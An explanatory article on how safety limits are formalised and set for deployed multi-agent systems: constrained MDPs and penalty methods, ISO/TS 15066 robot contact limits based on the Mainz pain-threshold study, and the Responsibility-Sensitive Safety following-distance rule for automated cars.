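# Harm, economic cost and safety limits as constraints on deployed multi-agent systems: who sets them and how they are enforced

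## What a constraint is and who is involved in setting one

A multi-agent system is a group of machines or programs that each choose their own actions and affect one another's results. Examples include the robotaxis in a city, the robots on a warehouse floor and the trading programs in a market. A group of machines run by a single operator is a fleet. A multi-agent system's objective is the quantity its builders want to maximize, such as trips completed, parcels delivered or profit. The system usually also has constraints, which are conditions it must meet even if doing so reduces the objective. A constraint can concern danger to people, damage to property or loss of money. Engineers have a precise mathematics for stating constraints and a large literature on how to satisfy them, but neither establishes who should choose the limits or whether a system can stay within all of them and still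 do damage.

For example, two warehouse robots might carry bins from the shelves to a packing station and share an aisle too narrow for them to pass each other. The objective is to make as many deliveries as possible in a run of, say, an hour. The constraint is that the robots must not collide. The objective and the constraint conflict because a robot that waits outside the aisle until the other comes out is safer but makes fewer deliveries.

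A human driver can follow the instruction "deliver as much as you can and don't crash", but a machine needs numbers. A cost function assigns a number to how bad a state or action is for the purposes of a constraint, and a threshold is the highest acceptable cost. The number doesn't have to represent money. In the aisle example, the simplest cost function assigns 1 to each collision and 0 to everything else.

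### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to write this down comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Its basic model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states $s$ (where the robots are, what they carry), a set of actions $a$ (advance, wait, turn), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The choice can be random, so a robot might advance 70% of the time in a given state and wait otherwise.

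A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a threshold $d$. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and state the problem in this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

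The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over all possible runs under policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and lower values make later events count for less. The examples below set it to 1, so every collision counts in full. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost is at most $d$. A policy is feasible if it satisfies the constraint, and an infeasible policy is rejected no matter how many bins it delivers. A system with several limits has a cost function and a threshold for each.

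### Several agents

With two robots, the next state depends on both robots' actions, and the model becomes a constrained Markov game. Each agent has its own actions and policy. The agents may share one reward, as robots in one warehouse would, or each may pursue its own, as cars from rival companies do.

Constraints in such a game can attach to one agent or to several at once. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated test tasks for safe learning, gives each agent costs that depend on the state of the world and on that agent's own action. That suits a speed limit, which one robot can obey or break by itself. But whether it is safe for one robot to enter the aisle depends on whether the other is entering too, so the cost of a collision has to be a function of both actions, $c(s, a_1, a_2)$. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*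 (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) calls this a coupled constraint and uses the example of a road intersection, where nobody can tell from one car's action alone whether there will be a crash.

*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) traces the idea of constrained agents to the economist Gérard Debreu, who in 1952 introduced games in which one player's choices limit what another may do, and to a 1965 result by Rosen for the case where all players face the same constraints. When agents have separate objectives, the usual solution is a constrained Nash equilibrium. *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes* defines this, for players who each have their own limits, as a set of policies where any player who changes policy while the others keep theirs either breaks its own limit or gains nothing.

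An equilibrium of this kind satisfies the constraint but can still be a poor outcome. Suppose one robot occupies the aisle all day while the other waits outside and delivers nothing. The waiting robot cannot enter without a collision, and the other would gain nothing by leaving.

### How strict the limit is

How strict a constraint is depends on more than its threshold. If each collision has a cost of 1 and $d = 0.1$ per run, the robots may average one collision in every ten runs under the formula above. This is an expected-cost constraint, so individual runs can exceed the limit as long as the average does not. A fleet that completes 1,000 runs a day could have 100 collisions a day and remain within its limit.

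A probability constraint instead caps the chance that a run contains any collision. A hard constraint must hold at every moment of every run. The table shows whether four long-run patterns meet an expected-cost limit of 0.1, a probability limit of 10% and a hard limit of no collisions.

| Pattern per 100 runs | Average collisions per run | Runs with a collision | Expected-cost limit | Probability limit | Hard limit |
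|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collisions | 0 | 0% | met | met | met |
| One collision in each of 10 runs | 0.1 | 10% | met | met | broken |
| Ten collisions in a single run | 0.1 | 1% | met | met | broken |
| Five collisions in each of 10 runs | 0.5 | 10% | broken | met | broken |

A pattern that meets the expected-cost limit also meets the probability limit when both are set to the same number, because the probability of at least one unsafe event is never greater than the expected number of them (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). If runs average 0.1 collisions, for example, at most 10% of them contain a collision. Meeting the probability limit does not guarantee meeting the expected-cost limit, as the last row shows. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) also notes that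 the two formulations are not equivalent. It presents a training method that accepts both, which was used for policies run on a humanoid robot and a small drone. The two limits are equivalent when a run can contain only one failure. If a collision ends the run, the average number of collisions equals the probability of one.

The ten collisions in an hour in the third row suggest that something has gone badly wrong, but neither the average nor the probability reflects this. Some designers therefore constrain the tail of the distribution. One measure of the tail is conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe as common in finance. Over the worst 1% of runs, it is 10 collisions for the third row and 1 for the second.

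Hard constraints suit quantities where a single breach does lasting damage. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, since exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware. For several agents, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) formulates a cooperative game whose constraints apply in each state rather than on average. Wachi and colleagues observe that policies with guaranteed safety usually earn less reward. Hard limits are also difficult enough to learn under that engineers often leave them to a run-time filter, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions. Research still most commonly uses the expected-cost version, which allows some collisions by design, so a claim that a system "satisfies its safety constraint" is ambiguous unless it specifies the kind of constraint.

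### Why a penalty is not a constraint

A designer can also drop the limit and subtract a penalty for each collision from the reward, so that the program maximises $r - \lambda c$ for some fixed $\lambda$. This approach is appealing largely because ordinary learning software can handle it without modification, but it is generally not equivalent to setting a limit on collisions.

Suppose the two robots can work in a fast way, with 10 deliveries and 0.2 collisions per run on average, or in a cautious way, with 6 deliveries and none. The limit is 0.1. The best feasible plan is to toss a coin before each run and work fast half the time, which gives 8 deliveries and exactly 0.1 collisions. Now replace the limit with a charge of $\lambda$ deliveries per collision. Fast work scores $10 - 0.2\lambda$ and cautious work scores 6. If the charge is below 20, the robots always work fast and collide at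 twice the acceptable rate. If it is above 20, they always work cautiously and give up two deliveries per run for no reason. At exactly 20 the scores tie, along with the score of every mixture, so nothing in the penalised problem picks out the half-and-half plan. (Twenty is the shadow price of the limit: the gain in deliveries per unit of loosening.)

*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a suitable penalty is enough to enforce a constraint. Sometimes every optimal policy for a constrained problem is randomised, whereas a problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between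 them. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards guarantees that a learner will find that policy.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, gives a one-variable problem in which the correct answer is not even tied for the best score at any penalty coefficient. When the coefficient is below 1, the penalised solution violates the limit. When it is above 1, the solution stays further within the limit than it needs to and performs worse as a result.

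There are cases in which penalty and constraint do coincide:

- The threshold is extreme, an exception that *ReLOAD* notes. If the warehouse tolerates no collisions, any charge above 20 produces the cautious plan, which is the right one.
- The problem is convex (roughly, its trade-off curve has no dents) and the designer knows the correct coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the constrained optimum then also optimises the penalised problem, though it may share that place with other answers, as in the tie at 20. They add that deep learning rarely offers convexity and that designers rarely know the coefficient.
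- The charge applies only to the excess over the limit and has the right shape. *CSPO* (2026) states that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, typically match the constraint only as the coefficient goes to infinity, while certain penalties with a kink can match it at a finite value. In the warehouse, a charge of more than 20 on each unit by which the average exceeds 0.1 gives exactly the half-and-half plan. With a squared charge and a coefficient of 1,000, the robots still average 0.11.

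In experiments, results can be very sensitive to the penalty weight. In a simulated task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a penalty of 1 led to policies with massive constraint costs, while a penalty of 5 led to policies that never learned to earn any reward. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested seven candidate weights for each of three behavioural constraints in a navigation task. None of the 343 combinations produced a policy that met the constraints and performed the task well. These are small simulated problems, and a longer search might have done better, but the number of combinations multiplies with each added constraint.

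Ramirez and colleagues also make an argument that is more about accountability than optimisation, and it may matter more for deployed systems. An outsider can check whether a system meets a limit of "at most 0.1 collisions per run" and can object to the limit, and anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number. An outsider can't interpret a penalty coefficient of 20, and an engineer who lowers it to 15 relaxes the safety requirement in what looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for some quantities, such as a mild preference for smooth driving, and they concede that a constraint which holds on training data may fail on new data.

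Penalties have a further weakness when there are several agents. With one decision-maker, the right penalty at least gives the right total. At a penalty of 20 per collision, both ways of working score 6. Adding 2 for the 0.1 collisions that the limit allows gives 8, the number of deliveries at the true optimum. Alatur and colleagues prove that this can fail in a game. In their example, two agents each choose option 1 or option 2. They jointly earn 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they differ. The cost is 1 when both choose 2 and 0 otherwise, and the average cost must not exceed 0.5. If each agent randomises separately, the most they can earn on average within the limit is about 3.09, with each choosing option 2 about 71% of the time. The penalty method sets a penalty of 1 and gives a total of 3.5, which is more than they can earn within the limit.

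A shared coin toss that sends both agents to option 1 or both to option 2 would earn 3.5, but agents who act independently have no shared coin. The penalty favours either both choosing option 1, which earns only 3, or both choosing option 2, which incurs twice the permitted cost. The penalised score does not distinguish the safe choice from the unsafe one.

### What the mathematics leaves out

All of this assumes that somebody has already chosen $c$ and $d$. In the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, $d$ is "a specified threshold", and the formalism has no symbol for whoever specified it. Ji and colleagues' benchmarks likewise include the cost functions and thresholds in the definition of the problem, alongside the laws of motion. The designers decided that a robot in their simulated rooms incurs a cost when it touches a pillar, enters a hazardous area or displaces a fragile vase, and the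 learning program has to keep those costs down.

In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) criticises fixing constraints at design time, since traffic and other conditions change after deployment. The proposed method forecasts these conditions and adjusts the constraint to suit them, which substantially reduced collisions in driving simulations. A person still chooses the goal of avoiding collisions and the formula for a safe gap, which is a fixed distance plus an amount that grows with speed.

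The formula leaves out four roles. A specifier decides that a collision costs 1 and that 0.1 per run is tolerable. The specifier might be the robots' manufacturer, the warehouse company, a standards committee or a government agency. The builder turns the limit into a working machine and makes consequential choices, such as whether 0.1 is an average or a probability, or whether to replace the limit with a penalty. The enforcer prevents or penalises a breach, and can be a device that cuts the motors, a supervisor or a court. The fourth role is that of the person or group who bears the harm, such as a human worker in the aisle with the two robots. Harm means a setback to their interests, whether or not any cost function records it.

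One company can be the specifier, builder and enforcer, while the worker has none of these roles. In the example, each tolerated collision allows 20 more deliveries. The company benefits from those deliveries, but the worker suffers the injury if the robot hits them. The cost function assigns the same cost of 1 to hitting the worker and to denting a bin.

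## Contact and distance limits for robots near people

In the warehouse example, hitting a worker carried the same penalty as denting a bin. Safety standards for industrial robots, by contrast, set separate limits for a fingertip, a shin and a forehead. A safety limit is a threshold on a physical quantity, such as force, speed or distance, meant to prevent injury. Safety limits matter most for collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence.

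Designers have two main ways to protect people from such robots. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person but limits the force of contact. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before anyone comes within reach. Both impose hard constraints, so a series of gentle contacts does not offset one that exceeds the limit.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) 2016 technical specification *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO/TS 15066) was the first international document to give numerical contact limits. ISO's 2011 robot standard required that contact cause no injury but gave no maximum force, according to *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* (2016), a guide from Robotiq, a company that makes robot tools. Under the 2016 specification, a robot that traps the pad of the forefinger on a person's non-dominant hand may exert at most 270 newtons per square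 centimetre (N/cm²), roughly the weight of 27 kg resting on one square centimetre.

### The pain study in Mainz

That number comes from a University of Mainz experiment described in full in *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014). The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella body of the country's statutory workplace insurers, paid for it. Each participant sat or stood in a rig, with supports such as vacuum mattresses to keep the body still (DGUV, *Pain threshold map*). A machine then pressed a square probe with rounded edges, about 1.9 cm² in area, against one of 29 points on the body. At most points the force rose by 5 newtons per second. The participant pressed a button when the pressure became painful, and the probe withdrew. The team tested each point three times.

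The probe carried a film of 184 tiny sensors, because the same force hurts more when it concentrates on an edge. The film could not cover the probe's corners, where pressure tended to be highest, so the team estimated the pressure there by extrapolation.

The 100 participants, 57 men and 43 women, were healthy adults aged 18 to 66, with a median age of 31.5. Forty worked in metalworking firms, and the rest were students and staff of the university and people they knew. At the pad of the non-dominant forefinger, the median pain threshold was 58 newtons of force and 185 N/cm² of peak pressure. The pressure threshold varied fourfold, from 84 N/cm² at the tenth percentile to 341 N/cm² at the ninetieth. Muttray and colleagues attribute most of the variation in force thresholds to differences between people rather than to the measuring method.

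The researchers also checked for skin damage. Over 12,047 measurements, they counted 16 small bruises, on ten people, and 12 slight abrasions. None appeared after only one measurement at a point. They concluded that pain thresholds are a safe limit for clamping forces in healthy people.

### From a pain threshold to a limit

Muttray and colleagues left the choice of limits to the ISO committee. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide for manufacturers and users, prints the table that ISO/TS 15066 adopted and explains that each pressure limit is the third quartile of the Mainz results, so about three-quarters of the participants had reported pain by the time the pressure reached the limit. At 270 N/cm², most of the Mainz participants would have been in at least slight pain, although Robotiq describes the specification's key idea as contact that causes neither pain nor injury.

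The choice of quartile also weakens the finding about bruises. Each participant stopped the probe at their own threshold, so nobody with a threshold of 84 N/cm² experienced the limit of 270 N/cm². The experiment therefore did not test whether the limit would harm such a person, although they might well be unharmed.

The force limits are based on injury rather than pain. DGUV's research institute, the IFA, reviewed 180 publications to find forces whose effects would fall below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which covers minor injuries. For the hand, this gave 140 newtons. In Mainz, 95% of participants had reported pain at the fingertip by 118 newtons, so 140 newtons through the same small probe would hurt almost everyone, but the pressure limit would normally rule out that contact first. The force limit governs contact with broad or padded surfaces, which can overload deeper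 tissue or knock a person over without much pressure at any one point.

A robot has to stay within both limits. These are some of the values in DGUV's table:

| Point on the body | Peak pressure when clamped (N/cm²) | Force when clamped (N) | Multiplier for a free impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forefinger pad, non-dominant hand | 270 | 140 | 2 |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 190 | 140 | 2 |
| Forearm muscle | 180 | 160 | 2 |
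| Breastbone | 120 | 140 | 2 |
| Shin | 220 | 130 | 2 |
| Middle of the forehead | 130 | 130 | none |
| Chewing muscle | 110 | 65 | none |

Contact limits double for free impacts, in which the body part can move away. This doubling comes from two older publications, not from the Mainz experiment. The head has no multiplier, and DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot reach a person's head.

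The insurers' earlier recommendations, quoted by Muttray and colleagues, were more permissive and tolerated contact as long as it caused no bleeding wounds, fractures or other lasting damage to the skeleton. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes the later criterion, which is the onset of either pain or injury, such as swelling or a small bruise, depending on the collision risk. For mild collisions, DGUV treats the contact as an unpleasant strain rather than an injury and uses pain as the test. The insurers proposed the criterion and funded the measurements, and the ISO committee made the result an international limit.

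Pain is a practical criterion because researchers can measure it on volunteers without injuring them. It also usually begins before damage does, which leaves a safety margin. But pain is a sensation, and Muttray and colleagues caution that force in newtons and pressure in N/cm² are only surrogates for what a person feels.

ISO/TS 15066 gave the limits in an informative annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. In February 2025, ISO moved the specification's content into ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for robot applications. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the new standard contains both pressure and force limits. On 7 September 2026, the European Commission listed the standard under the EU's Machinery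 Directive, so a manufacturer who follows it can now presume that a product meets the legal safety requirements it covers.

ISO 10218-1:2025 creates a class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard and relaxes the requirements on their controls. Its companion, ISO 10218-2:2025, requires a reduced-speed function that limits robots to 250 millimetres per second. It also lists a default reliability level for each safety function, but designers may choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

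### From a force to a speed

A robot cannot know how hard it will hit someone, but it can control how fast it moves. The usual way to convert a force limit into a speed limit treats the body part as a spring. When the robot strikes a hand, the energy of their relative motion goes into compressing the hand, and the force peaks when the compression does. Setting the two energies equal gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

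Here $F_{\max}$ is the force limit, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $m_H$ and $m_R$ are the effective masses of the hand and the robot. When one mass is much larger than the other, their combination $\mu$ is close to the smaller one, so a light hand that can recoil absorbs little of a heavy robot's energy.

DGUV gives the hand a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 newtons per metre. The force limit for a free impact is twice 140 newtons, or 280 newtons. Suppose the hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg. A common approximation for the robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts carrying 2 kg counts as 12 kg. The reduced mass $\mu$ is then 0.57 kg, and the highest permitted speed is 280/207, or about 1.35 metres per second.

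The pressure limit can be stricter than the force limit. If the pressure is even over a contact area $A$, the highest permitted force is the pressure limit times $A$. For a free impact on the back of the hand, the pressure limit is 380 N/cm², so it is stricter than the force limit when the contact area is below about 0.74 cm². An edge that touches 0.2 cm² of skin may exert only 76 newtons, and the speed limit drops to 0.37 metres per second.

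### Checking the finished machine

These calculations assume that the hand is a perfect spring and that the motors stop pushing on contact. DGUV therefore expects the integrator, the company that combines the robot with its tools and workpieces, to measure the force and pressure of the contacts identified in its risk assessment. The robot strikes or squeezes a measuring device that contains a spring and sensors and should record at least 1,000 readings a second. If either force or pressure is too high, the integrator usually lowers the robot's force and speed settings first. If the pressure is still too high, the integrator has to change the design, for example by adding padding or enlarging the contact surface.

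The measured force depends on whether the measuring device can move. DGUV requires the device to stay fixed during the test, even for a free impact, in which a real hand would recoil. In the example above, the robot's full 12 kg would press against a fixed spring, and at 1.35 metres per second without braking it would produce nearly 1,300 newtons instead of 280. ISO's *Robotics* (2023), the test-method specification ISO/PAS 5672, includes procedures for using a device that can move and for converting the readings of a fixed one.

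Stiffness matters too. An impact that produces 280 newtons on a spring of 75 newtons per millimetre produces only 162 on one of 25, although the energy is the same. A force limit therefore means little unless the test device is specified with it. To convert between devices, the spreadsheet behind IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) finds the reading at which a device has absorbed as much energy as the body part may absorb:

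$$\int_{x(F_D)}^{x(F_{\max})} f(x)\,dx = \tfrac{1}{2}k\,\Delta x^2 + F_D\,\Delta x, \qquad \Delta x = \frac{F_{\text{new}}-F_D}{k}$$

The left side is the energy the body part absorbs as the force rises from $F_D$, at which the robot detects contact, to the limit $F_{\max}$. The function $f(x)$ is the body part's resistance when compressed by $x$. On the right, $k$ is the stiffness of the device and $F_{\text{new}}$ is the limit to use with it. In IFA's example, the robot detects contact at 50 newtons and the integrator uses a padded device with a spring stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. The limits for the back of the hand are then 250 newtons of force and 205 N/cm² of pressure.

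IFA also warns that many installed robots needlessly exceed the limits because their safety parameters are wrong. In those cases the limits themselves may be sound.

### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring aims to prevent contact altogether. The robot needs enough distance to stop before a person reaches it, even if the person keeps walking towards it. The usual formula for the minimum distance is

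$$S = v_H(T_R+T_S) + v_R T_R + B + C + Z_H + Z_R$$

The table gives each term for a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. All the values are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_H(T_R+T_S)$ | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
| $v_R T_R$ | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
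| $B$ | The robot's braking distance | steady braking over 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can reach past the sensor before detection | an arm stretched over a floor-level scanner | 0.85 m |
| $Z_H$ | Uncertainty about the person's position | assumed | 0.10 m |
| $Z_R$ | Uncertainty about the robot's position | assumed | 0.02 m |
| $S$ | Minimum distance | | 1.86 m |

The person's walking and reach make up four-fifths of this distance, so halving the robot's speed, with the same braking force, reduces it only to about 1.46 metres. A sensor that detects an outstretched arm directly would reduce it more.

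The calculation also depends on how fast people are assumed to move. Someone running at 3 metres per second would need a separation of 2.42 metres, so a robot that started to brake at its programmed distance of 1.86 metres could still be moving when the person reached it.

### Hard cases

For a sharp tool whose point touches one square millimetre of skin, the pressure limit reduces the permitted speed to less than 2 centimetres per second. This effectively rules out contact with the tool, so the sensible response is to change its shape. Muttray and colleagues report that some companies had already replaced angular tools with rounded ones after hearing the interim results. The limits work less well for a blade that slides across the skin, because it can cut without pressing hard. ISO/PAS 5672 excludes friction and shearing from its test methods, so the integrator has to identify that hazard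 separately.

Suppose the robot from the speed example hits a hand resting on a table. The hand cannot recoil, so $\mu$ rises from 0.57 to 12 kg. DGUV allows a brief peak of 280 newtons, provided that the lasting force does not exceed 140 newtons. Even to meet the peak limit, the robot would have to slow from 1.35 to about 0.30 metres per second, so an integrator who overlooked the table would set the speed about four and a half times too high.

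The limits also provide little guidance on how long a person can remain trapped. In Mainz, the force on the fingertip took about 12 seconds to reach the median threshold, and the probe withdrew as soon as the participant pressed the button. A worker whose hand is trapped may not have a button within reach. A force limit alone does not provide a means of escape, but DGUV requires one, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes.

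In the Mainz tests, women's force thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's. Metalworkers tended to have higher thresholds than other participants, but the difference was statistically significant at only six body points. Muttray and colleagues left it to the ISO committee to decide whether such differences should affect the limits, and the table sets the same limits for everyone.

The experiment covers differences in health less well than differences in age. Among the healthy adults tested, thresholds rose by an estimated 4% per decade of age, though this might be due to chance. The team excluded pregnant women, people with clotting disorders, manifest osteoporosis, skin diseases or chronic pain, and anyone taking blood thinners or painkillers. Some others declined to take part because they feared pain. The researchers state that their safety finding does not transfer to people who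 are ill. Under DGUV's guide, operating instructions should take the operator's state of health into account, so it falls to employers to consider the workers whom the experiment left out.

**Several robots around one person.** DGUV's table has no values for simultaneous contacts. The limit is higher for a free impact because the person is assumed to be able to move away, but a second robot can prevent that. If one robot arm pushes a worker's forearm against another robot, the permitted force falls from 320 newtons to 160, even though the first robot is moving exactly as before. This is a coupled constraint, like the one on collisions in the warehouse aisle.

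DGUV counts all the robots in a collaborative system as parts of one machine, so an integrator who installs two arms in one system has to assess them together. If the arms belong to separate systems, the employer's workplace assessment would have to cover them together.

The effects of permitted contacts can also add up. All the bruises in Mainz followed repeated measurements, and one participant's calf bruised after a third measurement, taken two days after the first two. Muttray and colleagues expected that a robot would rarely clamp the same body part twice in quick succession. That is reasonable for one robot whose operator investigates each incident, but less reasonable when a worker moves among ten robots.

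The combined effect of distance limits is easier to predict. If a person stands midway between two robots from the earlier example, the robots must be more than 3.7 metres apart for both to keep working at full speed. In a tighter space, at least one has to slow down or stop, which reduces output.

### The revision of the biomechanical data

ISO/TS 15066 included a note that its force and pressure values would probably change. The values for free impacts were the least well supported. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute for factory automation, acknowledges that no complete set of verified limits existed when the committee published the specification. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, write that earlier impact studies had too few subjects and too narrow a scope to support reliable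 limits.

Fraunhofer IFF has since tested impacts directly by swinging a pendulum at volunteers and raising the energy until they felt slight pain, according to DGUV (2018). The researchers estimated limits for untested body parts by grouping them with similar ones, then used a further study to set values for 21 body parts. By late 2019 the institute considered its data sufficient for a full set of verified limits. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* is narrower and describes impact tests at two points on the body in 37 adults aged 19 to 32.

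ISO began work on a replacement for the 2016 specification in June 2025, four months after publishing ISO 10218-2:2025. *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the project register of the German standards institute DIN, lists the replacement as ISO/AWI 15066-1, on biomechanical thresholds and data. The new standard's title covers contact with "robots or moving machine parts", a broader scope than that of the 2016 specification.

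Based on the newer measurements, some limits may become stricter. For an impact on the back of the hand, the limits in the 2016 table are 280 newtons and 380 N/cm², compared with 250 newtons and 205 N/cm² in IFA's example. The two sets are not directly comparable, because IFA's values depend on a particular device and smooth out pressure peaks. If the committee adopted a pressure limit of 205 N/cm², the highest permitted speed for the 0.2 cm² edge in the earlier calculation would fall from 0.37 to 0.20 metres per second.

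## Distance and behaviour limits for automated vehicles

An automated car in traffic, like a robot keeping its distance from a person, has to allow for its own reaction time and braking distance. It also has to allow for the car in front, which is moving and may brake at any moment. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the best-known rule for this, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which was developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology.

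RSS is an attempt to express the legal duty of care mathematically. Under this duty, drivers must take reasonable care but may assume that others will behave reasonably too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues formalise five common-sense rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

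### The safe following distance

Suppose one car is following another, both travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car needs a large enough gap to stop without hitting the front car, even in the worst case the assumptions allow.

1. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond. At worst it is accelerating at 3 m/s² during that time, so it covers 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 7.9 metres and reaches 16.5 m/s.
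2. It then brakes at 4 m/s², the least braking it guarantees, and needs another 16.5² / (2 × 4) = 34.0 metres to stop.
3. The front car brakes at 8 m/s², the hardest braking the rear car allows for, and stops in 15² / (2 × 8) = 14.1 metres.
4. The gap has to cover the difference, which is 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres.

In general, with speeds $v_r$ and $v_f$ for the rear and front cars, response time $\rho$, acceleration $a$, guaranteed braking $b_r$ and hardest braking $b_f$, the minimum distance is

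$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. Comparing the places where the cars stop is enough, because the front car brakes harder. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car becomes slower, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

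If the rear car guarantees braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 22.7 metres and the safe gap falls to 16.5 metres. The table shows how many cars an hour could pass along one lane if every car were 5 metres long, drove at 15 m/s and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Hardest braking of front car | Guaranteed braking of rear car | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 16.5 m | 2,510 |
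| 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 23.2 m | 1,920 |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 27.8 m | 1,640 |
| Stops instantly | 4 m/s² | 41.9 m | 1,150 |

Raising the assumed braking rate from 4 to 6 m/s² increases the lane's capacity by about half. At a gap of 27.8 metres, each metre removed lets roughly 50 more cars through per hour. This is the shadow price of the distance limit if the objective is traffic flow. The extra capacity is safe only if the car can brake at 6 m/s² whenever it has to.

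The assumption about how hard the front car can brake involves a similar trade-off. If the rear car allows for harder braking, fewer real drivers will brake harder than assumed, but the gaps grow. In the last row, the rear car treats everything ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set these parameters, since the values determine what a driver may assume about everyone else.

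### A standard without values

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, published the main technical standard on the subject, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must take into account, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. Developers set the values for these assumptions. A companion guide covers ways to find and check the values (IEEE, 2024).

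Two developers could therefore both follow the standard, one assuming that the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² and the other at up to 6 m/s². With the other parameters from the example, the first developer's car would leave a gap of 27.8 metres and the second's 23.2 metres. An outsider would need to know both braking values to tell which car was more cautious.

IEEE's working group states that the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The group's officers in 2022 included employees of Uber and of Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service (IEEE status report, 2022).

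### What the proof guarantees

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the aim of RSS as safety rules that are mathematically proven to prevent collisions when followed. The proof for the following distance works by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance, so the gap must become unsafe before a collision can occur. At that moment the car must begin its "proper response", which is to brake after at most $\rho$ seconds. By the definition of the safe distance, this response ends without a collision, either with a safe gap or with the car at a standstill. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

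The argument depends on these premises:

- The car knows where the other road users are and how fast they are moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and propose independent sensing systems to reduce them.
- The car does not set off when the gap is already too small.
- It responds within $\rho$, accelerates by no more than $a$ in the meantime and then brakes by at least $b_r$.
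- The front car brakes no harder than $b_f$ and does not reverse.

If all four hold, the car never hits the one in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the method to lane changes, junctions and hidden road users, and conclude that no collisions can occur if every road user complies. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the proof requires all traffic participants, not just the automated car, to satisfy certain constraints.

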